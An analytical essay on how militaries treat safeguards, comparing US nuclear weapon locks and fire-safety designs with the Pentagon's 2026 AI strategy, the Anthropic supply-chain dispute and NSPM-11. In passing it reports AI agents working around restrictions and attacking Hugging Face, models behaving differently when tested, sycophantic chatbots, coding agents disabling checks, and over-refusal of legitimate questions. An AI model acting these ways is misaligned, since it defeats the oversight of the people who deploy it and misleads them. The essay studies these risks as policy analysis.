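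Strategic Air Command adopted a real lock partly to save money. It wanted to employ fewer crews, who would be on duty more often and need to sleep during their shifts. That meant relaxing the rule that two people always watch each other, so the command needed a technical safeguard in its place. Some of the safety the lock added therefore made up for a weaker human check.

### Protection against fire and impact

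Bomber crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium, and the Pentagon then set numerical limits on the risk of accidental detonation. Between 1968 and 1972, Sandia's engineers developed a new safety design to meet those limits. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the detonators. Electricity can pass through it only by way of a "strong link", a switch that closes in response to a signal too unusual for a fire or a short circuit to produce. The design also includes a "weak link", a part needed for detonation that fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the barrier gives way.

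Sandia kept this safety hardware separate from the coded locks because the two have to work at different times. A commander wants the coded lock open soon after the order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. A safety switch should close as late as possible, preferably once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target.

Sandia and Los Alamos also recommended explosives that are much harder to set off by accident. These deliver less energy for their weight, and the Navy did not use them in the W88 warhead for its Trident submarine missiles, partly to preserve the missiles' range and payload. The strong link could also reduce readiness, because some aging F-4 fighters on alert in Europe could not send its special signal in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send the signal when they entered the lock code, but the Air Force chose to bypass the switch when loading the bombs, which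 left them on alert with one of their two protections against accidental detonation turned off.

Installing the new design in older weapons took far longer than installing the coded locks had. In February 1974, Sandia engineers proposed to their management that the laboratory modify older bombs. Some of Sandia's vice presidents objected that this would suggest the laboratory had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. The engineers then briefed the official in charge of military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission, without success.

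That November, Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler put the warning in writing. He recommended that the government retire or modify seven types of air-delivered weapon over the next decade and replace four others. Until then, he wrote, it should keep such weapons on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". According to Stevens, the response was mostly delay disguised as further safety studies. Sandia took a display of burned and crushed weapon parts to hundreds of briefings, and two senior officials who saw it were furious.

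The first bombs with the new design entered service in 1976, and in 1979 the Pentagon accepted in principle that it should deal with the older weapons. But officials kept avoiding questions about the warhead in the SRAM, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert, until Senator John Glenn took an interest, Sandia's directors testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* exposed the problem (National Security Archive, 2022). In 1990, sixteen years after Fowler's letter, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney permanently banned the missile from bombers on peacetime alert. Schlosser credits much of the success to Bob Peurifoy, the Sandia engineer who had pressed for the letter and kept campaigning.

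The armed services did not always get their way. After a review found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the launch circuits of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile, the Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars. It had first proposed smaller changes, but a civilian official and the Pentagon's senior adviser on nuclear weapons insisted on more.

### What a record without detonations proves

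In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that failures like these come from how large organizations work. Backup systems interact in ways nobody foresaw. Leaders care about readiness and reputation as well as safety. People who fear blame for a near-accident have a reason to hide it, so the organization learns too little and the same kind of accident happens again.

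The Thule crash shows how a backup can become a danger. Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 flying over the early-warning station there around the clock so that, if the station went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether an attack was the cause. If one of the bomber's own weapons had detonated nearby, the blast could have cut off contact with both the station and the plane, and headquarters might well have concluded that an attack had begun.

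There is also evidence that the military concealed information. The physicist who wrote the 1959 Sandia study had to collect accident data from armed services that were reluctant to share it. In the 1970s, the Joint Chiefs did their own study of the stockpile and did not give Sandia the results, although a Sandia employee had worked on it full-time.

A defender of the system could reply that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and that the last switch at Goldsboro worked as its designers intended. In the 1970s, senior officials used the lack of accidental detonations to justify further studies and gradual replacement rather than rapid repairs.

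Eighty years without an accidental nuclear detonation rules out very high levels of risk. But if the risk were 1% a year, there would still be a 45% chance of such a record. At 3.7% a year, the chance would be about 5%. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the standard the Pentagon adopted in the late 1960s was one in a million a year for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. Eighty years is too short to show whether the United States came close to that.

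Later designs corrected known faults, so the record is much stronger evidence against Sagan's more pessimistic conclusions about learning than it is evidence that officials could safely wait.

### Helping a rival avoid accidents

A nuclear power also has reason to care about its rivals' safeguards, because an accident on their side could start a war. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines when states help rivals improve those safeguards. The United States shared information about coded locks with the Soviet Union during the Cold War but later refused to share similar technology with China. Ding attributes the difference to the complexity of the technology. A government can share the basic idea of a lock without revealing much. More advanced devices require experts to discuss how they fit into a weapon, which could expose secrets, so sharing them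 depends on trust that scientists on both sides have already built.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the same precedent to AI and also stresses earlier contact between experts. It warns that technical help with safety could advance China's AI capabilities, and suggests that talks about risk management or incident reporting may therefore be safer than technical cooperation. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear security, strategic competition has derailed official US-China engagement on the subject, though experts from the two countries still met near Beijing in July 2026.

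### How far the comparison with AI goes

The nuclear case is fairly good evidence of how armed forces treat safeguards that slow them down. They resisted both the coded locks and the new safety design, and outsiders had to push for each. The locks advanced faster because a president wanted them, since they helped prevent anyone from using the weapons without his permission. A leader has much the same reason to pay for AI systems that follow orders. Making those systems act with restraint in rare, unmonitored conditions is more like protecting nuclear weapons from fire, which was slow to find a sponsor.

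The comparison is weaker on cost, because alignment is likely to cost more than a lock on a warhead, and the buyer will be less sure that it works. A warhead does not act on its own, and engineers can burn one of its parts to see how it fails. An AI agent may look for a way around its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and may behave differently when it detects a test. Sandia could also install the same safety design in one type of weapon after another, whereas AI developers have to test each new model again.

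A nuclear detonation would also be impossible to overlook, and according to the 1959 study, even an accidental one would threaten the whole arsenal politically. An AI failure can go unnoticed for weeks or pass for an ordinary software fault, which puts less pressure on a government to pay for prevention. But small AI failures are common and usually survivable, so an armed force that reports them honestly can learn a lot from them before a disaster.

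The locks also restricted everyone except the president, whereas some AI safeguards would restrict the leader too, for example by keeping a useful system out of service until testing is finished. The closest nuclear parallel is Fowler's request to limit alert duty for unsafe bombs, which no president backed as Kennedy had backed the locks.

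## The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pushed the armed services towards more speed and less caution, whereas President Kennedy had forced them to accept coded locks they did not want. On 9 January Hegseth signed a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), addressed to senior Pentagon officials, military commanders and agency directors. The memorandum calls for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration prefers to call the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth calls the adoption of military AI a race, writes that "speed wins", and wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

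Hegseth starts with seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents to help run battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another, GenAI.mil, is a website that offers commercial AI models to the department's three million civilian and military staff. He demands speed for both, even though an agent that exceeds its orders in the kill chain could kill people, while a chatbot that drafts a travel policy badly wastes a few hours of work.

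### What "imperfect alignment" means

Hegseth writes under the heading "Speed Wins" that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment or estimate either risk.

The defense secretary may well have meant AI alignment. The paragraph is about how fast to adopt AI, and people who work with AI models will read "alignment" that way because they often argue about speed and alignment. On this reading, he knows that the systems may not reliably do what their operators intend and accepts that risk to get them sooner.

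In the disputed sentence, Hegseth could instead be telling his staff not to wait until every office agrees. He uses words related to "alignment" twice elsewhere in the memorandum, both times to mean agreement between policies. His strategy is "aligned with" the president's AI plan, and he wants the department's older AI guidance brought into line with his own. The sentences around the disputed one concern learning speed, cycle times and adoption rates, which describe an organization rather than a model. Later he is impatient with "equities", Washington's word for the interests that each office wants to protect, and he prefers competing small teams to central planning.

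It is unclear from the wording which he meant. This makes little practical difference, because the orders that follow put pressure on anyone who delays an AI system, whatever the reason. But it does affect how we should describe the decision. Hegseth is knowingly careless about alignment only on the first reading. On the second, he wrote a public strategy for bringing AI agents into combat planning without discussing whether they will stay within their orders, which would be an oversight and perhaps easier to correct than a deliberate choice.

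Even on the first reading, the sentence is hard to dispute, because no developer has achieved perfect alignment and everyone who uses AI accepts some imperfection. The useful question is how much to accept in a given system, and Hegseth sets no limit.

### Who gains from speed and who can refuse

Hegseth backs the sentence with changes to how the department judges people and distributes money. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the Pentagon's AI work, must measure how quickly each pace-setting project deploys its systems and report the results monthly to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. Each military department, combatant command and agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own, which the office ranks by speed and impact. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it affects their missions.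 Planners whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

None of the measures in the public text counts faults, though "impact" could include harm and the strategy's classified annexes may contain other measures. Suppose one project leader fields an agent in March and discovers in June that it exceeds its permissions. That leader has three good monthly reports before the bad one. A second leader spends the same three months testing, finds the fault and fixes it. The second leader has three poor reports to explain, and nobody will know what the tests prevented. Hegseth also writes that failure "accelerates learning and improvement", which might protect the first leader when the fault comes to light but does nothing for the second.

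Companies that sell to the Pentagon face similar pressure. Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". The only other criterion he ranks as highly is a model's "objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning. He also requires contracts to allow "any lawful use", a clause that soon led to a dispute with Anthropic.

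Thirty days is not long for the work involved. A developer tests a model before releasing it, but mostly with the instructions, tools and monitoring of its own products. OpenAI's rerun of its July test showed how much a model's behavior can depend on that setup. A military customer that gives the same model other instructions and access to other networks therefore can't rely on the developer's results. It has to run its own tests, approve the model's security and install it within the month, then repeat the process when the next model comes out.

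Hegseth mentions testing only as part of a list. He wants to eliminate "blockers to data sharing", security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The sentence is ambiguous. Read strictly, it calls for removing whatever holds up testing, which would be good for safety. But the last item, "other policies that inhibit", implies that everything before it, including testing, is a policy that slows things down. The same ambiguity appears in the War Department's report of a speech Hegseth gave at SpaceX that month. He said that barriers to test and evaluation now count as "operational risks" and that "we are blowing up these barriers".

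The strategy does this through a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which Hegseth called a "SWAT team" in the speech. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute and refer other obstacles to the deputy secretary. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and also receives the monthly speed reports, so the official who wants projects to move faster also oversees decisions about whether a test is worth the delay. The board is evidence of an incentive to skimp on testing, but news reports have not yet identified a test it waived, so we can't yet say whether anyone has acted on that incentive.

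Congress can still refuse, because the board has no power over statutes. The law requires realistic operational tests before a major weapons program, such as a new fighter aircraft, goes into full production. But a chatbot subscription or a software agent will seldom count as a major weapons program, and many of the rules that do cover such systems are department policy rather than law, including the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. A commander can also decline to rely on a system in an operation, though that would lower the usage figures. Test officers and security officials can object too, but they now have to win an argument for the objection to stand. An office that denies the AI office's request for data must justify the denial to the under secretary within seven days.

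A Pentagon memorandum on drone defenses applies the same thinking in more detail. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the department's announcement, officials must treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who refuses a request to use a counter-drone system must send a written reason to a central task force. If an official does not act on a request within 30 days, the applicant notifies the defense secretary's office. The announcement mentions no duty to explain an approval.

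Much of this is sensible. Officials can give temporary approval only where tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable, and the announcement rules out compromises to public safety. The services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. A radio jammer stays the same from month to month, so an old test remains good evidence. The rule would work badly for an AI model that the department replaces within 30 days of each new release, because every replacement is a material change.

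### Is slowness the bigger risk?

The best argument for Hegseth's strategy is that delay also kills people. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. An army that spent years perfecting its defenses against cheap drones would lose soldiers in the meantime. These deaths are easy to overlook because accident boards don't investigate deaths caused by a weapon's late arrival. Waiting is also not always the cautious choice, because an old model can be less reliable than its replacement.

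Early use also exposes faults that tests miss, and could teach the department about its models much faster than laboratory testing. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of revealing it, while 30 million prompts would produce it about 300 times.

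But it learns only if users notice the bad answers and report them. Defense One (2026) describes research in which people relied on an AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". The public strategy requires feedback from operators "within days", but it includes no process for handling reports of near-accidents and no protection for the people who make them. Learning from use also works only for faults that people survive, so it suits GenAI.mil much better than Agent Network.

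Supporters can also point out that the law still applies. In his speech, Hegseth defined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the laws that govern it. This answers the fear that the department will use AI illegally, but is a weaker answer to the fear that an AI system will do something its operators never ordered, because few laws specify how to test for that.

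Hegseth's comparison also has a logical gap. Even if the total risk of slowness is greater than the total risk of misalignment, it may still be worth waiting two weeks for a test. Suppose a system would save 100 lives a year but cause 40 deaths if the army fielded it today. Fielding it today is better than waiting a year to remove every fault, because the delay would lead to 100 deaths to prevent 40. But if two weeks of tests would prevent 30 of the 40 deaths, and the delay would lead to about four, the army should run the tests and then field the system. The numbers are invented, but most real decisions about testing have this form. They concern a particular test of a particular system, so a general statement that one risk outweighs the other doesn't help to make them.

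Some officers seem uneasy about the pace, and Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (May 2026) found open reservations within the armed forces. Khlaaf and West argue that talk of a race with China lowers safety thresholds. This criticism fits the memorandum well, since Hegseth justifies nearly every change by the need to win a race.

### The testing office and the Chinese ship

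In May 2025, eight months before the strategy appeared, Hegseth ordered deep staff cuts at the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the people who buy them. The armed services still have their own testers, so the cuts do not show that any AI system went into service untested. But those testers answer to leaders who often want the weapon, and the Osprey program skipped tests under that kind of pressure. Staff at an independent office are among the few people who can ask about missing tests without putting their own service's program at risk.

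In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly caused a clash with China. The report, which circulated in the US military, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September.

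The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* recounts what four anonymous sources told CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot a mixture of classified intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which one source said "almost started a war". Military officials treated the report as ordinary intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, and prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and discovered the mistake.

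The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and the account rests on unnamed sources. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

If the account is right, this was an ordinary error in which the chatbot got the cargo wrong and several people passed its answer on without checking it. Nothing in the account suggests that the chatbot worked around a restriction or concealed anything, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A perfectly obedient chatbot could have made the same mistake. The second use of AI made things worse because it took a guess that was recognizable as one in a chat window and put it in the standard format, which made it look like the work of an intelligence service.

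Alignment could still have played a part. Developers train chatbots partly on what users like, which can make a model too ready to agree with them. Defense One cites a Princeton paper that found a popular chatbot's default behavior made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. If the analyst already suspected a nuclear cargo and the chatbot confirmed it because its training favored agreement, that would be a mild case of misalignment. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without seeing the analyst's prompts. The analyst may also have misused the chatbot. CNN could not establish whether it was a government or commercial system, and giving classified intercepts to an unapproved commercial chatbot would have been a serious security breach regardless of what the chatbot answered.

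The same uncertainty weakens the link to Hegseth's strategy, since the analyst may not have used a tool that the strategy supplied. But some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI puts pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, and one source said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Officials familiar with the systems also said that the government has no single standard for checking what AI produces. A department that ranks its AI projects by speed will tend to increase the pressure on analysts, and its rankings give no credit for time spent checking.

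The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes another case, in which the military overlooked a note that one of its targets was a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. By his account, the shortage of people to check targets predates the AI strategy. The shortage becomes more dangerous when software can propose thousands of targets. The error with the school was again a failure of verification, which better alignment would probably not have prevented.

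These two cases are therefore better evidence that the Pentagon has not kept enough people, or given them enough time, to catch an AI system's mistakes. They are only weak evidence that it neglects alignment in particular. The same people would have to catch a misaligned agent, and that would be harder. Anyone who compared the report with the manifest could have found the chatbot's error, but an agent that had learned to hide a shortcut might leave no discrepancy to find.

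### A new command and a new rule for software

The government kept pressing for speed. In June, the president told the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply robotic and autonomous systems to all the services. The military has 11 combatant commands and last created one in 2019, for space. The Straits Times quotes Hegseth's reason for the new command: "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it".

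*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memorandum of 30 November that sets a tight timetable. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should start operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, so Congress could attach conditions on testing. But the officials in charge write that if Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so they evidently hope to do a good part of the work either way.

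Creating a command could help with alignment, because one four-star officer would be responsible for systems that many offices now buy and run under different rules. That officer could impose a common testing standard and keep a common record of faults. But if the command is judged by how many machines it fields and how cheaply, its commander will have the same reason to shorten tests as the leaders of the pace-setting projects, with much more money and authority.

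The best evidence on the other side is an instruction on software that took effect on 8 September. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes its main rules. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, encourages the use of AI to write code but classes the result as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. Developers must check AI-written code for subtle errors as well as security flaws, record which models produced it, and remain "fully accountable" for the result. The department's components must also set risk-management requirements for each AI-enabled capability, check that it meets them before deployment, and monitor its performance afterwards.

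The department accepted this burden eight months after Hegseth told it to move faster. This suggests that Pentagon officials will accept burdens for the sake of caution when they can picture the failure, such as a bug in a weapon's software, and know who will have to answer for it. The instruction also addresses a problem close to alignment, since a misaligned coding agent could insert a flaw or disable a check to make its work pass, and a careful reviewer might catch it.

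But human approval protects the software only if the reviewer has time to understand the change. If a programmer can properly review ten changes a day and AI tools start producing 50, the team can hire more reviewers, hold back the other 40 changes or approve them without really reading them. Hiring costs money and holding changes back slows delivery, so a team whose superiors measure speed will be tempted to approve changes it hasn't properly read. The instruction makes the developers responsible for what follows, but it does not relieve this pressure.

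It is also mainly about how people write software. Performance monitoring will show whether an agent completes its tasks but may not show whether it exceeded its authority, and none of the provisions Harper describes requires a test for that.

Finally, the instruction is departmental policy, not a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board can waive its requirements, including human review of safety-critical code.

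## The Anthropic dispute and the demand for controllable AI

The "any lawful use" clause in Hegseth's January strategy lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, whatever its developer would prefer. Anthropic refused to accept this and insisted on keeping two limits in its contract, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. These barred the Pentagon from using Anthropic's model Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. By May it had agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on a later memorandum.

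Hegseth made the designation on 3 March under two laws. The designation allows the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of its own defense work and that of its contractors. Anthropic challenged the use of each law in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system, and that Anthropic did not fit this description. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, and it permanently barred officials from enforcing that half of the designation.

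On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other half by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, add unwanted functions to it or otherwise manipulate it. The majority concluded that a supplier can pose this risk without meaning any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports two parts of the government's evidence. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and the company had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority considered that fear reasonable. The majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term,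 not to its public statements. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

Anthropic has since challenged the Washington ruling, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a mid-November summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Meanwhile, the surviving half of the designation remains in force. A contractor must remove Claude from its defense work only if a contracting officer tells it to in writing.

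Both of Anthropic's limits were usage restrictions, not matters of alignment, and the two sides disagreed about who may rule out a lawful use. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, would have Congress decide, rather than the company, the courts, or the executive branch with its own reading of "lawful".

The Pentagon has a reasonable case. If every supplier could forbid certain operations, a planner would have to check several companies' terms before using software the military had already bought. Voters also can't remove a company's managers. But a company is normally free to decline a sale, and "lawful" is a weak limit where Congress has written few rules and the executive interprets the ones that exist. The Pentagon can usually leave a supplier that disagrees out of a contract without calling it a security risk.

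### What a developer can lose by being careful

The Washington court's reasoning matters more for alignment than the original dispute. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court still found a risk because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. According to Mondaq, the majority accepted that the way a company trains a model can constrain military operations. Developers also align their models through training, so under the ruling a law about supply-chain risks can apply to some alignment work.

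The Pentagon may have been right to complain about the refusals. *The Alignment Veto* found that safety training can make models refuse questions they should answer, and Anthropic later resolved the cases the government cited. But a developer could conclude more broadly that any trained reluctance in a government model is a commercial risk.

The easiest response would be to make that model refuse less in general. But an agent that declines to answer a question and one that declines to use another user's password both leave a task unfinished. Training that rewards finishing and penalizes holding back could therefore also make an agent less likely to stay within its permissions. Nobody has shown that this happened to any model the Pentagon bought. A careful developer could train the two behaviors separately, but that would take more work than reducing refusals across the board.

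A limit on autonomous weapons can also be a safety precaution. If a developer doubts that its model is dependable enough to choose targets, barring that use is much easier than making the model dependable. Under "any lawful use" terms, the developer has to deliver the model anyway, and the customer decides whether the model is ready.

The threat of a designation puts more pressure on a developer than the threat of losing a contract. Suppose, using invented numbers, that defense agencies provide 1% of a developer's sales and defense contractors another 6%. Losing only the Pentagon's business would cost the developer 1% of its sales. A designation could also cost it much of the other 6%, since contractors may have to keep its model out of their defense work, and some may find it simpler to stop using the model altogether. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*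 points out that the ruling could affect other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

Developers may also say less about their models' faults. The California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, while the Washington court saw no such connection. That disagreement may leave companies unsure whether publishing a model's failures could expose them to retaliation.

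Still, the Washington court's broad reading could help a government that wanted safer AI. If the law requires no malice and covers unwanted functions, the Pentagon could try to use it against a developer whose careless training produced an agent that breaks out of its restrictions. So far, though, officials have used the law against a developer for refusing too much.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

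President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June, while the lawsuits were under way. It replaces a memorandum by President Biden and applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Trump tells them to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He also demands that every AI system they adopt have four properties, defined in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The examples in the table apply these properties to the army logistics system that Eurasia Review described.

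| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | How the logistics system might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It sends fuel to the wrong depot on an ordinary day |
| Robustness | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including some it was not meant for | It sends fuel to the wrong depot when an enemy jams its position data |
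| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives | It learns to maximize the number of deliveries, when the commander wanted fuel where units were running short |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action as needed | An operator suspends it, and one of its agents goes on redirecting convoys |

Steerability comes closest to alignment, and controllability is roughly the opposite of loss of control. A system can have one without the other. Operators can control a badly aligned system if they watch it closely and can stop it in time, at least until they stop watching or the system becomes too fast to follow. A well-steered system that operators cannot stop is safe only while the steering keeps working.

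The definition of steerability leaves out part of what alignment means, because people could shape a system towards the right objectives without making sure that it sticks to them when nobody is checking. Trump comes closer to that idea elsewhere in the memorandum, where he orders the Pentagon to revise its autonomous weapons policy to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". An agent that uses a password without permission to finish its mission fails this standard even if the mission succeeds.

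Trump also orders agencies to prioritize research into technologies that provide the four properties. This is unusually direct support for something close to alignment research from an administration that otherwise complains about caution. But he sets no budget or deadline for the research, while agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could get the most advanced models quickly. An official without time for both would have reason to change the purchasing rules first.

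The testing duties are more specific. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI and to draw up a joint strategy for managing its risks. Trump also wants a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money. Officials may keep the testing methods classified, which is understandable, since an enemy could study them for weaknesses. But outside researchers may then never find out whether the tests include tasks that an agent can finish only by exceeding its permissions.

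The general requirement for testing lists confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability as the qualities that tests should assure, but omits robustness, steerability and controllability. The omission may be careless drafting, since every system must have those three properties anyway. But an agency in a hurry could test everything on the list without checking whether an AI agent obeys an order to stop.

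To enforce these policies, Trump's memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with it. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Most readers took the termination rule as a response to Anthropic, but it could also apply to a company that keeps supplying models nobody can steer, because steerability is part of the same policy. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. If they do, alignment work would bring a developer revenue as well as costs.

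People who have worked on military AI were fairly positive about the memorandum. Shanahan, the retired general, told Breaking Defense that he saw no dramatic break with Biden's policy and that it emphasizes "the right things about testing, steerability, and controllability". Nguyen thinks the administration requires both speed and safeguards. He notes that under Biden, a civilian standards body ran the testing of frontier models and companies took part voluntarily. Trump moves the testing into the national security agencies and makes passing it a condition of the contract.

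Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who directed its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, also sees more continuity than change. He doubts whether the administration will carry out what it wrote, because it has acted as though nothing limited its power. A harsher statement from the civil liberties group EPIC, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), calls the promises to respect constitutional rights "lip service".

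### Alignment as a military capability

An administration that wants speed would also ask for steerable AI, because a weapon is useful only if commanders are willing to use it. They will leave it in storage if it might attack their own troops, ignore a recall or refuse to fire. By this argument, alignment is part of what makes a weapon effective, so an army should pay for it out of self-interest, much as presidents paid for coded locks that kept nuclear weapons under their control.

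Some invented numbers show how strong the argument can be. Suppose that an autonomous system is worth 10 to a commander on each mission where it follows orders and does 190 worth of harm on each mission where it does not. The commander gains by using it only if it disobeys on fewer than 5% of missions. At 6% it loses an average of 2 per mission, so a sensible commander would not use it. If alignment work brings the rate down to 1%, the system is worth an average of 8 per mission. Even if that work reduced the system's performance by a fifth, the system would still be worth about 6, so the army would benefit from accepting a fairly heavy alignment tax.

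Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a June letter to Hegseth that an incident with an autonomous weapon could lead an ally to restrict American access to its bases or airspace. A commander on the battlefield might overlook this risk, but it would give an enemy a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident.

The Anthropic dispute is some evidence that the Pentagon values obedience, since it gave up one of the leading models partly because it feared a refusal at a bad moment. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from depriving itself of that talent and technology. But a model can disobey by doing too little or too much, and the Pentagon acted against one that did too little. Commanders notice refusals and are annoyed by them, but if an agent exceeds its authority and delivers exactly what they wanted, they may not ask how. Military self-interest therefore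 protects much less against agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, which were trying very hard to complete their tasks, than it does against refusals.

A commander also relies on the disobedience rate measured in testing, which may differ from the true rate. Suppose the system in the example disobeys on 1% of missions in trials but 8% in combat. The commander expects to gain 8 per mission but instead loses 6. The commander has an incentive to buy a system that obeys in trials, and a developer can build one without making it obey in war.

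Good trials are also expensive. To be 95% confident that a system disobeys on fewer than 1% of missions, testers need about 300 realistic trials with no failures. They have to start again with each new version of the model, and Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release.

Longer missions make the problem worse. If an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of overstepping its authority with each action, it will do so at least once in about 1% of tasks that take ten actions and about 63% of tasks that take 1,000. Armed forces that test agents on short tasks and then let them run a supply network for a week could be badly surprised, even if the model hasn't changed.

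More capable agents add a difficulty that extra trials may not solve. A weak agent may stay within its permissions because it can't find a way around them. Its record of obedience is little evidence of how a stronger replacement will act on finding a weakness that only the new model can see. A capable agent may also recognize that it is being tested and behave accordingly. Trials still catch crude failures, but a run of good results could produce the complacency that Rendall and colleagues expect.

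Another weakness of the argument is that a requirement can go largely unmet in practice. On 14 October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes what the official responsible for each project told the auditors. Six officials had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said their system's requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment.

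Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, which officials are not strictly bound to obey. The auditors were also not checking compliance with NSPM-11. But controllability depends on monitoring, so three uncertain officials out of ten is a poor starting point for complying with the memorandum. The division that teaches the rest of the Pentagon about responsible AI had approval to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and the auditors were told that it was unlikely to fill the others. Hiring those seven people would be one of the cheapest improvements for a military that considers alignment a military capability.

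### Who can switch the system off

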